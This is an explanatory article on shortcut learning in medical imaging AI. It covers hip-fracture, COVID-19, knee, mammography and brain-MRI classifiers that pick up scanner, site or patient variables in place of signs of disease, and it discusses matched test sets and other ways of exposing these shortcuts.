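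Fifteen of the 19 variables had a statistically significant association with fracture, and the other four did on at least one machine. Most of what a network could read from these images would therefore help it predict fracture. A model that received only the process variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image to those variables did not improve the prediction.

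### Building a matched test set

To find out whether the image model relied on such variables, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 fracture images and chose new images without fractures as controls.

They first measured how much each fracture image differed from every possible control using Gower's distance, which averages the differences over all the variables. For a category such as sex or scanner, the difference is 0 if the two images agree and 1 if they do not. For a number such as age, it is the gap between the two values divided by the variable's full range in the data.

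Suppose Eastgate's patients range in age by 80 years, and it finds a fracture in a woman of 82 who has had a fall and was imaged on machine A. One possible control is a woman of 78 who has also fallen and was imaged on the same machine. She differs only in age, by 4/80 or 0.05, so her average distance over the four variables (age, sex, fall and machine) is about 0.01. A man of 42 who has not fallen and was imaged on machine B has a distance of about 0.88.

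The program then goes through the fracture images one at a time and pairs each with the closest control not yet used. Old women who have fallen should then be about as common among the controls as among the fractures, and so should images from machine A. Knowing the profile then no longer helps to predict who has a fracture. Matching makes p equal to q in the formula for the AUC from the hospital alone, (1 + p − q) / 2, which gives 0.5.

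Missing records make the matching less exact. About a third of the images had no recorded department, and the researchers treated "missing" as its own category, so two images without a department count as alike even if they came from different ones.

They built four such test sets, one with random controls and three with increasingly strict matching. The last two columns below give the share of fractures the model flagged and the share of controls it correctly cleared. Both columns come from an earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018).

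| Test set | Images | Patients | AUC | Fractures flagged | Controls cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 2,256 | 0.78 | 74% | 74% |
| Random controls | 416 | 275 | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 217 | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 411 | 186 | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

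The random set, which serves as a check, raised the share of fractures from 3% to 50% and excluded most of the images, but the AUC hardly changed. With full matching, the AUC fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The interval includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing.

Each test set contained the same 207 fracture images, with the same scores, so the entire fall came from the controls. The model wrongly flagged 26% of the images without fractures in the full test set, but 63% of those in the fully matched set, where the patients and paperwork resembled those of fracture cases.

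### How far the fall to chance can be trusted

Badgeley and colleagues concluded that their model had predicted fractures indirectly, from patient and process variables, rather than from signs of a broken bone. The AUC can also be lower on a matched set for several other reasons, which weaken this conclusion to different degrees.

Harder images seem unlikely to explain the whole fall to chance after full matching. Images in the fully matched set may be harder to read, because the people in it were 74 years old on average, compared with 61 in the full test set, and old hips are more often worn or misshapen. But matching on age and sex alone raised the average age from 67, in the random set, to 75, and the AUC fell only from 0.77 to 0.76. Harder images would also lower a good detector's score without reducing it to chance.

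A related worry is that some of the variables result from the fracture. A doctor who sees a patient unable to stand will mark the order as a priority, so matching on priority tends to select controls whom a doctor also suspected of having a broken hip. This makes the test harder but still fair, because these are the patients for whom a doctor would want the software's opinion.

A more serious problem is that a matched set can hide a model's real ability to detect fractures. The model's score might combine some evidence of fracture with a larger contribution from the scanner and the patient's frailty. Matching stops the second contribution from separating fractures from controls, but it still varies from image to image, which adds noise. If the evidence of fracture alone would give an AUC of 0.76, and the other contribution has three times the standard deviation, the AUC on the matched set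 would be only about 0.59 (assuming both follow normal distributions). Comparing each fracture only with its own matched control would remove most of this noise.

The study's other results suggest that something like this happened. A model that combined the image with the patient and process variables reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the same variables without the image, so the image seems to have added information. The image features may contain some evidence of fracture that the image-only model could not separate from the scanner's influence, or they may record the scanner and the patient in more detail than the hospital's files did. The gain is uncertain, because the process variables alone scored 0.89, slightly more than they did together with the patient variables.

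The experiment cannot show how much of the drop is due to the scanner, because no test set was matched on process variables only. Matching on pain and falls also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common machines, probably because the hospital sent different kinds of patients to different machines. The drop to 0.67 may therefore already include part of the scanner's effect.

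Other researchers have since tested one variable at a time. *DDxBasis* (2026) examines classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images and reused as feature extractors. For chest radiographs, it compares positive images from the view in which a condition is rare with negative images from the view in which it is common, and then does the reverse. A classifier that ignores the view should have about the same AUC in both comparisons, but the AUCs differed by 0.225. For the rotation of the film, the gap was only 0.046. It was 0.051 after the black corners that rotation creates were filled in, so the classifier had not been using the corners. A gap can also reflect real differences between the patients in the two groups.

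*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds an inverted test set, in which the link between the confounder and the label is the reverse of the one in training. A model that depends on the shortcut loses much more performance on this set than on a matched one, because the shortcut is now misleading rather than just useless.

The fully matched hip set has only 411 images, from only 186 patients. Images of the same patient are not independent, so the published interval is probably too narrow. If the repeats halved the effective number of images, the interval would widen to roughly 0.44 to 0.60. It would still be far below 0.78, but it would not exclude a weak ability to detect fractures.

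### A fracture detector that passed

The hip model was also poorly suited to learning what a fracture looks like. It was trained on only 572 fractures, shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels, and based its predictions on ten numbers that mostly described the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues chose this simple design so they could train and compare many models quickly. Because of its limitations, they repeated the matching test on a much stronger detector.

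Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, had trained that detector on images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and reported an AUC of 0.994. A small network first located the neck of the femur, the short stretch of bone below the ball of the hip joint, and cropped the film around it. The crop reduced films of more than 3,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024 without losing detail. Shrinking the whole film to 299 pixels across would merge about a hundred original pixels into one, which could erase a fine crack. The crop also removed most of the film's edges, where side markers and printed text usually sit.

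Gale's team built their labels from surgical records and radiology reports, trained a network on them and had a radiologist review the images on which the network and the labels disagreed. After several rounds, label accuracy on the test set rose from about 95% to more than 99.9%.

The detector had an AUC of 0.99 on a random set of fractures and controls from Adelaide. Its AUC was also 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.0) on the set matched on every available variable.

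The Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on, probably not including the exact scanner. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) evaluated the same detector in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* and noted that the hospital's dataset did not include scanner models or imaging settings. The reanalysis therefore left open whether the detector used the scanner model, the variable that was easiest to identify from the Mount Sinai images.

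However, the detector could not have relied much on the scanner. For a single two-way variable to produce an AUC of 0.99, p − q would have to be 0.98, so one group of scanners would need to have taken about 99% of the fracture images and 1% of the others. This is very unlikely, especially since the test images all came from the emergency department. The detector must have found most fractures from the bone itself, though a small contribution from the scanner would have gone unnoticed.

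The two detectors differed in almost every respect, including hospital, patients, labels, resolution and cropping. The Adelaide development set also had 4,861 fractures, more than eight times as many as Mount Sinai's training set. Badgeley and colleagues suspected that the small number of fractures led their model to rely more on the confounders, but the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

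Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found weaknesses that matching had not exposed. On 81 hip images from Stanford, the detector still ranked fractures above healthy hips, with an AUC of 0.980. But at the cut-off fixed in Adelaide, it caught only 75.0% of the fractures, compared with 95.5% on 400 Adelaide images. To catch 97.4% at Stanford, they had to lower the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.0001. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it did not reflect the shift in nearly all of them. Different equipment or patients could have caused the shift, but the study did not trace the cause.

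They also found six Adelaide images with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone in older people. The detector was wrong on half of them, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. Some hips are harder to read, but the matched controls in Adelaide did not include enough of them to lower the AUC.

A matched test would be most useful where the fracture is hardest to see. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes OccuNet, which outperformed radiologists and emergency doctors at finding fractures in patients whose first radiograph showed no definite break but whose CT or MRI scan confirmed one. Little of the fracture is visible in such radiographs, so clues about the patient or the scanner would help a model more than usual.

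### Counting the same evidence twice

A detector that relies on patient and process variables can mislead a doctor even when its score is accurate, because the doctor already knows many of those variables.

A patient might have a 3% chance of a hip fracture before her doctor considers her history. She is old and has had a fall, and the doctor judges that this makes the odds six times higher, which raises the chance to about 16%. The software then reports that her image also makes the odds six times higher. If it has found a crack in the bone, the doctor should multiply the odds by six again, which gives a chance of about 53%. If it has only recognised an old patient on the emergency department's machine, the image adds nothing and the chance is still about 16%. The doctor cannot tell from the score which of these has happened.

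Badgeley and colleagues simulated this situation with naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from each source as though the sources were independent once the diagnosis is known. They compared it with a joint model that learned from the image features and the other variables together, so it could account for their overlap.

| Information used | Without the image | Naive Bayes | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
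| Patient variables, with the image added | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and process variables, with the image added | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The joint model was significantly better both times, but only by 0.02 and 0.01. Naive Bayes still did better than the same variables without the image, so in this simulation double counting reduced the benefit of adding the image but did not eliminate it.

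These small gaps probably understate the problem. Raising everyone's estimate in the same proportion would leave the AUC unchanged, but a doctor would treat a 53% chance very differently from a 16% one. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with the image, though, because naive Bayes also treats age, falls and body mass as independent of one another.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest radiographs with and without a network's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The network used only the image. Measured against the combined opinion of five specialists, its AUC was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The predictions improved performance when they indicated with high confidence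 that a condition was absent, and worsened it when they were uncertain.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model in which a radiologist's final log-odds are

b × (evidence from the network) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

with b and d both equal to 1 for someone who combines the two perfectly. The version that fitted best had radiologists treat the network's evidence as independent of their own, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. They double counted, but they also gave the network only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent. A doctor who behaved like this would put the woman with the fall at about 27% when the image had added nothing, which is too high but much closer to 16% than to 53%.

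That experiment covered overlap of every kind, most of which probably arose because the network and the radiologist were looking at the same lungs. It did not test whether the network had inferred the patient's history from the pixels. Clinical history improved performance by 4%, and the network's predictions had about the same effect with or without it, so there was no sign that overlap with the history in particular caused problems.

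*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of how overlap affects a decision-maker who treats overlapping evidence as independent. With little overlap, the software's advice always helps. With moderate overlap, weak software makes decisions worse, and only sufficiently accurate software makes up for the double counting. With a lot of overlap, combining the two is never best, and either the person or the software should decide alone. A detector that gets its score from the patient's age and the emergency department's scanner shares much of its evidence with a doctor who has read the referral.

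Badgeley and colleagues accept that a program that makes decisions on its own may benefit from using such variables, although the pneumonia detector's results at Indiana are a reason for caution when the program moves to another hospital. For software that advises a doctor, they propose giving the model the recorded variables explicitly and reporting how much each one adds to the risk. If the model raised a woman's risk because she was past menopause, a doctor who knew she was taking hormone therapy could then adjust the estimate.

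## COVID-19, knee and mammography datasets told apart by their source

Badgeley and colleagues could match fractures with healthy hips from the same scanner because one hospital had supplied both. Such matching is impossible in some datasets. Developers often build training data by joining public collections, and may take every diseased image from one and every healthy image from another. If Eastgate supplied all the diseased patients and Westbrook all the healthy ones, p would be 1 and q would be 0 in the formula (1 + p − q) / 2. A program that recognised only the hospital would then reach a perfect AUC of 1.

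### COVID-19 radiographs in 2020 and 2021

Early in the pandemic, few radiographs of infected patients were public. Most researchers who trained a COVID-19 detector took their positive images from a single repository, to which doctors around the world uploaded pictures, and their negative images from older collections, such as the NIH's. Many reported very high accuracy.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, reviewed the first such detectors. One team reached 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images from the repository and 50 healthy ones from the data-competition site Kaggle. The Kaggle images were all of children, so a network could have done well by telling children from adults. Another team, which collected its images of both infected and healthy patients itself, avoided this problem and reached an AUC of only 0.80.

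Maguolo and Nanni then measured how much a network could learn with the lungs hidden. They combined the COVID-19 repository, which held 144 frontal images at the time, with the NIH, CheXpert and Kaggle collections. They shrank each image until its shorter side measured 360 pixels and covered the middle with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels. On a square image this hides 69% of the area and leaves a frame 30 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which collection each image came from using only the uncovered part.

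The AUC was 0.999 for telling any two of the older collections apart, and between 0.928 and 0.993 for telling the COVID-19 repository from each of them. Maguolo and Nanni then evened out the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions to hide obvious clues, this time using a smaller black square. The AUCs for the COVID-19 repository were still between 0.921 and 0.974. Compton and colleagues had identified collections from the centre of the radiograph alone, so clues to the source appear in both the centre and the edges. Maguolo and Nanni recommended that every paper using the repository also report how well a model does by recognising the source alone.

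The COVID-19 repository was the hardest of the four to recognise. With the largest square, AlexNet identified only 88 of its 144 images and mistook 33 for NIH images. Maguolo and Nanni had kept images uploaded by the same doctor together, as far as the records allowed, so that the network could not rely on recognising hospitals it had seen in training. They suggest that the repository has no strong signature because its images come from so many places, and that the network would therefore learn what the other collections look like and assign everything else to COVID-19.

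Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained AlexNet to distinguish COVID-19 images from those in two of the older collections, then tested it on unseen COVID-19 images and the third collection. The AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was Kaggle, and the network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. An AUC below 0.5 means that the network usually ranked Kaggle's images of children as more likely to show COVID-19 than the real cases. A hospital that installed such a detector might get an alarm for almost every patient because its images were unfamiliar to the network.

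*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes a similar reversal. A network trained on COVID-19 images from a German collection and pneumonia images from NIH scored perfectly on new images from those two sources, but its AUC on images from other sources was 0.38.

### What the COVID-19 detectors used

The experiment with blacked-out images showed that a network could get the answer from an image's source, but not that a detector would do so when the lungs were visible. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated whether detectors did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Research groups usually published instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The three researchers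 therefore built a representative detector and varied it slightly to produce hundreds of models to examine.

According to the researchers' department, the Allen School at the University of Washington (2021), the detectors kept their high performance on unseen images from the training sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. The researchers also trained detectors on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region. They expected the source to matter less in this dataset, but these detectors also did much worse on images from elsewhere.

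The team then used heatmaps to look for the cues. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. To test whether the markers mattered, the team swapped the printed text between a COVID-19 image and a negative one, and the detectors' output changed. The swap left the lungs unchanged, so the text must have caused the difference.

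They also trained generative networks to redraw negative radiographs to look like positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images usually fooled the detectors. This experiment covers more possible cues than the text swap, including ones nobody had thought to edit by hand. But it is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the text swap, because a generative network can also redraw the lungs and add real signs of disease.

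Changing the data made a much larger difference than changing the detector's design, which had little effect. The Allen School describes the main problem as worst-case confounding, meaning that all the positive cases come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. Because each source then has only one kind of patient, developers cannot use the usual remedies of balancing prevalence across sources or matching cases with controls from the same source.

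The adversary also fails when the source always agrees with the diagnosis. Janizek and colleagues minimised −log p(y | x) + log p(v | s), where y is the diagnosis, v is the view and s is the detector's estimate of the probability of y. If v is the source instead, the second term becomes log p(y | s), and an adversary that reads the score correctly makes the two terms cancel. The detector then gains nothing by recognising the disease, because any score that reveals the disease also reveals the source.

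The only dependable remedy is to collect different data. DeGrave and Janizek advised that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify likely confounders. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) notes that open datasets often lacked details such as patients' ages, so developers could not check or adjust for confounding by age. It also found that models trained on COVIDx, a popular dataset combined from several sources, did not perform as well on images from outside hospitals.

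A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, traced part of the problem with COVIDx to specific properties of the images. It used classifiers that each detect a single kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. These classifiers could separate the positive images in COVIDx from the negative ones. They detected no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, one from a single site and two from several institutions. Mixing institutions is therefore not harmful if each class of image is mixed in a similar way.

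These detectors probably affected few patients. Doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests, and DeGrave judged that clinical use of the detectors was rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it remains unclear why. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found no clinically viable models one year into the pandemic. It gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

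### Predicting beer and beans from a knee

In the data used to train the COVID-19 detectors, an image's source fully revealed its label. In most medical datasets the two are less closely linked, and developers may not suspect a link. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project on knee osteoarthritis, collected radiographs at several clinical centres. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, to identify the centre from the image, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients and their outcomes also differed significantly between the centres, so a network meant to predict outcomes could use the centre as a shortcut.

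In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling then tested how much a network could predict from such shortcuts. They used more than 25,000 of the project's knee radiographs and surveys of the patients' diets, and trained ResNet18 to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

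Training a network to predict from a knee radiograph whether a patient avoids refried beans helps show whether it can use information unrelated to the joint. If a network predicts which patients will need knee surgery with an AUC of 0.70, it may have found early joint damage, or it may have recognised a centre whose surgeons operate more often. Both explanations are plausible, and the AUC cannot distinguish them. Eating beans leaves no trace in the knee, so the state of the joint is very unlikely to explain a correct prediction of bean avoidance. An AUC above 0.5 on new patients must therefore come from something else associated with diet.

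Diet varies with where people live and with their age, sex and background, so using it as the target keeps the confounders while removing the medical evidence. A random target, like Liu and He's fake photograph collections, cannot do this because nothing in the images is associated with it, but it can expose a flaw in the testing procedure, such as the same picture appearing in both training and test data.

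These associations need to be fairly strong to produce the reported scores. By the formula for a single two-way variable, p − q must be 0.26 for an AUC of 0.63 and 0.46 for an AUC of 0.73. If sex were the only clue, for example, a gap of 0.26 could mean that women made up 66% of the patients who avoided beans and 40% of the rest. More likely, the networks combined several weaker clues. Many were available, since ZME Science reports that networks could identify the clinical centre with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%.

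The beer result is harder to interpret because a network could predict beer avoidance partly from anatomy rather than from traces of the scanner or centre. Men and women probably differ in how much beer they drink, and they certainly differ in the size and shape of their knees. Body weight may also be associated with beer drinking, and it affects the soft tissue around the joint. The result still shows that a high AUC doesn't prove a direct connection between the image and the target, but it doesn't measure how strong the acquisition signature is.

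Hill, Koback and Schilling tried removing the differences between centres and between manufacturers, but the networks still found other patterns that predicted diet. Dartmouth Health, where they worked, describes the attempts as only marginally successful in its article *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Hill says in the article that when the researchers prevented a network from learning one element, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

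We should expect this when clues overlap. Suppose most of Eastgate's patients live in the city and avoid beans, and most of Westbrook's live in the suburbs and eat them. A network can then predict diet largely by recognising the hospital. If the researchers use only Eastgate's images, the hospital no longer helps, but age, sex and race may still be associated with diet among Eastgate's patients. A network trained on those images can learn to rely on these clues instead, so the AUC may fall only slightly even if the hospital had been the main clue.

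The networks could also learn to predict the year a radiograph was taken. A human reader would see no sign of the date, but changes of equipment might explain the result, as with the hip radiographs. A network can use the date as a shortcut to the diagnosis if the mix of diagnoses also changes over time, for example because a study recruited its healthier patients first.

Hill, Koback and Schilling write that the year result "merely establishes potential", and that a model able to learn a variable does not necessarily use it in another task. The same limit applies to the centre, sex and race classifiers. The diet networks provide stronger evidence of such use, since they must have relied on something other than direct signs of diet, but it remains uncertain how much each clue contributed.

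The experiment also shows that heatmaps can mislead. The researchers produced heatmaps for the bean network, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that these were spurious. A heatmap of a knee will highlight some part of the knee whatever the network was trained to predict, and a reader who expects a medical explanation may find one in it. The COVID-19 team guarded against this mistake by editing the cues that their heatmaps had highlighted.

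The diet scores are a useful benchmark for researchers using networks to look for new medical facts. A network that predicted some unexpected illness from these knee images with an AUC of 0.70 would have done worse than the beer network, so its developers would need further evidence, such as a test at another centre or on matched patients, before claiming that the knee contained signs of the illness. The benchmark is rough, because an illness may be more or less strongly associated with the centre than beer drinking is. Testing several implausible targets would give a better idea of the range of scores than testing one. Ideally, these targets would have about the same links with age, sex and centre as the illness.

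### Mammograms from three collections

The knee researchers tried to remove differences between images from a single project. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) worked with three mammogram collections that had little in common. They wanted to know whether extra cancer cases from other sources would improve a breast screening model, and they first put every image through the same careful preparation.

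The main mammography collection, NLBSD, comes from the screening programme in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. It has 5,997 exams, almost all normal. The paper lists 149 as suspicious enough to recall the woman for more tests, which is 2.5%, but gives the prevalence as 1.29%. The other two collections contain only abnormal cases with biopsy results. CBIS-DDSM has 1,644 cases, taken on film and later scanned. CMMD, from China, has digital images of 1,775 patients.

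The researchers converted every image to the same 16-bit file format and applied the brightness corrections stored in its header. They inverted images where necessary so that breast tissue always appeared bright, and stretched each image's brightness to run from 0 to 1. They then found the outline of the breast, set everything outside it to black, and cropped the image to the breast with a 10% margin. They also flipped the images of right breasts so that all images faced the same way. These steps removed most of the obvious clues like those that had revealed which images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department.

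They then trained probes on the frozen features of Mammo-CLIP, a network already trained on mammograms. A probe trained to identify the collection was right for 99.7%, 98.8% and 100.0% of the images in the three collections. The average, called balanced accuracy, is 99.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. They split the data by patient, as Zech and colleagues did.

Scanned film has grain and scanning artefacts that digital images lack, so CBIS-DDSM should be easy to pick out. Newfoundland and CMMD are both digital, but they differ in more than equipment. Nearly all the Newfoundland exams are normal and all the CMMD cases are abnormal, so a probe might separate them partly by detecting disease. That cannot be the main explanation, because a probe trained on the same features to detect suspicious exams in Newfoundland reached an AUC of only 0.737. The researchers acknowledge that breast density,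 age and local imaging practice may also have contributed.

### Extra cancer cases that made screening worse

For the screening experiment, the researchers trained one probe on Newfoundland exams alone and three others on Newfoundland exams plus abnormal cases from the other collections. All the normal exams came from Newfoundland. They tested all four probes on the same unseen Newfoundland exams, using the same fixed cut-off. They also tested the three probes trained with added cases on mixed sets that also contained abnormal cases from the added collections.

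| Training images | AUC on Newfoundland exams | Suspicious images caught | AUC on mixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% | not tested |
| Newfoundland and CMMD | 0.644 | 55% | 0.653 |
| Newfoundland and CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% | 0.651 |
| Newfoundland and both | 0.620 | 53% | 0.648 |

Every addition made screening worse, and the three drops in AUC on the Newfoundland exams were statistically significant. The researchers stress that the loss grew as they added more sources, but the difference between adding one source and adding both is only about 0.02, and the confidence intervals of the three mixed probes overlap almost entirely. The results are therefore good evidence that the extra cases did harm, but weak evidence that two collections did more harm than one.

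Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the harm to a shortcut. Every image from CMMD or CBIS-DDSM was abnormal, so a probe could reduce its training error by recognising those collections, and would then learn less about subtle abnormalities in ordinary screening exams. Recognising the collection would not help on Newfoundland exams alone.

The results on the mixed test sets do not fit this explanation well. Suppose half the abnormal images in the Newfoundland and CMMD test set came from CMMD, and the probe ranked all of these above every normal image because it recognised their source. If it ranked Newfoundland's own abnormal images as well as before, its AUC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.644, or about 0.82. CMMD probably supplied more than half of the abnormal images, since it has about twelve times as many cases as Newfoundland has suspicious exams, and this would make the expected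 AUC higher still. The actual AUC was 0.653, so the probe seems to have given CMMD images hardly any advantage, even though its features contained enough information to identify them almost perfectly.

Dilution may explain more of the harm. Each training batch of 80 images included 20 positive ones. If the researchers drew these at random from the pooled positive cases, most would have come from CMMD or CBIS-DDSM once those collections were included, leaving far fewer of Newfoundland's own suspicious exams in each batch. The added cases mostly show clear, biopsied abnormalities, while a suspicious screening exam may show only a faint change that later proves harmless. A probe trained mainly on the added cases could easily do worse on suspicious screening exams without recognising any source. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a shortcut, but another run with a fixed number of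 Newfoundland positives in each batch could.

The researchers note that they tested only one feature extractor and kept it frozen, so a network trained end to end, or one that compared several views of the breast, might behave differently. They also note that Newfoundland is a single regional programme with its own equipment and patients, and that the significance test treated the four related images from each exam as independent, which makes the p-values somewhat too low. They regard the source classifier as a diagnostic tool and the study as a first description of the problem, and suggest testing methods that adjust for the source before giving up on pooled data.

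### How closely the source followed the label

The three cases differ mainly in how well the source alone predicts the label. In the worst COVID-19 datasets, the source determined the label, so it alone gave an AUC of 1. In the pooled Newfoundland and CMMD data, every CMMD image was abnormal, but Newfoundland images could be normal or abnormal. If all 1,775 CMMD cases were pooled with Newfoundland's 149 suspicious exams, CMMD would supply 92% of the abnormal cases and none of the normal ones, and the source alone would give an AUC of 0.96. In the knee data, every centre could have both patients who avoided beans and patients who ate them. The network that predicted bean avoidance could use the centre and many other clues but reached an AUC of only 0.63, so the centre alone would probably give less.

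A tight link between an image's source and its label makes a shortcut more useful in training, but does not guarantee that a model will use it. In the mammography data, the source alone predicted the label with a score of 0.96, yet the probe showed little sign of relying on it. The source scored up to 1 in the COVID-19 data, and editing the printed text on the images changed the detectors' output.

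How closely an image's source is linked to its label also determines what researchers can do about the problem. With the knee data, they can train and test within one centre, which removes the centre as a clue but leaves the patients' sex, age and race to deal with. The mammography team could check whether the added data had helped by testing only on Newfoundland exams, where normal and suspicious images came from the same programme. Developers of the early COVID-19 detectors couldn't run an equivalent test on their own data, because neither source contained both infected and uninfected patients.

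## Scanner and site recognised from brain MRI

The scanner's effect is easier to isolate in brain MRI than in the three mammogram collections, which differed in equipment, patients and disease. Brain studies often scan healthy volunteers and record their age and sex, so researchers can pick similar people from two studies. A few projects have also scanned the same volunteers on several scanners.

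### Two similar scanners and matched people

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, built a dataset in which each scan's source should have been hard to recognise. They chose 296 people from Cam-CAN, a Cambridge study of ageing, and 296 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The groups were matched by age, and each included 146 women. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with the same number of receiving channels and similar pulse sequences, though the scanner models differed. Researchers who pool brain scans rarely have data that match this closely.

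Glocker and colleagues then prepared the scans as is done in careful brain studies. Their software removed the skull from each image, corrected the smooth shading, aligned the brain to a standard template, and rescaled the brightness inside each brain to the same average and spread. After these steps, the differences between the two studies' scans were not obvious to the eye.

A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, was trained to identify which study each person's scan came from. It was correct for 96.96% of people after rigid alignment, which only shifts and rotates the brain, and for 98.82% after affine alignment, which also stretches it to the template's size. Guessing would be correct half the time.

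The forest could still recognise the source when it received maps of grey matter instead of the scans. Such a map gives the probability that each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) contains grey matter, so the original brightness should no longer affect the result. The forest's accuracy ranged from 80.24% to 96.62%, depending on the mapping software and the type of alignment. The scanner had apparently affected where the software drew the borders between tissues, which would also affect any volume calculated from such a map.

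Closer alignment made the source easier to recognise. Glocker and colleagues suggest that interpolation may be responsible. To move a brain onto the template's grid, the software calculates each new voxel by blending neighbouring voxels from the original scan, which can leave a pattern that depends on that scan. Closer alignment may also have helped because a given voxel then shows the same part of the brain in everyone, which makes small differences in brightness easier to detect.

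To test whether a scan's source would distort a prediction, they trained random forests to tell men from women. Sex was a convenient stand-in for a diagnosis because they knew it for everyone and could choose how strongly it correlated with the site.

| People used for training and testing | Accuracy, rigid alignment | Accuracy, affine alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites, equal mix of sexes | 82.6% | 79.7% |
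| Cam-CAN only | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Sexes split 80/20 at one site and 20/80 at the other | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

When every woman came from one site and every man from the other, the accuracy was close to that of the source classifier. The affine column shows that the forest was using the site. Men have larger heads on average, and affine alignment removes this clue, so accuracy on the matched data fell from 82.6% to 79.7%. On the fully confounded data it rose from 94.6% to 99.0%, although alignment had removed some of the evidence of sex. Affine alignment had also improved the source classifier.

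The effect is weaker in the 80/20 split, where site alone would give 80% accuracy. If the evidence from anatomy were normally distributed, a program that combined it perfectly with the site would reach about 88%, so the forest's 85.9% suggests that it only partly used the site. A developer who saw 85.9% would have little reason to be suspicious.

Accuracy fell most when the forest was trained on UK Biobank and tested on Cam-CAN after affine alignment. It reached 62.2%, compared with 77.7% for a forest trained and tested within Cam-CAN. A link between site and sex cannot explain this drop, because each site had almost equal numbers of men and women. The forest had probably learned thresholds for brightness or shape that did not hold on the other scanner. Scanner differences can therefore reduce a model's accuracy even when site does not predict the label.

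### Seventeen studies and 41 sites

In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) applied Name That Dataset, the game Torralba and Efros had played with photographs, to brain MRI. They gathered 35,320 scans from 17 studies. They kept only about 1,500 scans from each of the two largest studies, so that these would not dominate, and mainly used scans of healthy people, which left roughly 11,000 scans.

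A random forest classifier identified which study a person's brain MRI came from 71.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for guessing in proportion to the studies' sizes. Instead of the images, it used 125 measurements per person that the program FreeSurfer had calculated from them: the volumes of 55 brain structures and the average thickness of 70 areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

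The studies had recruited different people, which accounts for part of the score. One enrolled children aged nine and ten, while several others enrolled people in their seventies. A forest that received only each person's age and sex was right 37.9% of the time. The rest may not come entirely from scanners, since volunteers can also differ in education, health and other ways. But the forest could also separate two autism studies, ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II, whose volunteers had similar ages.

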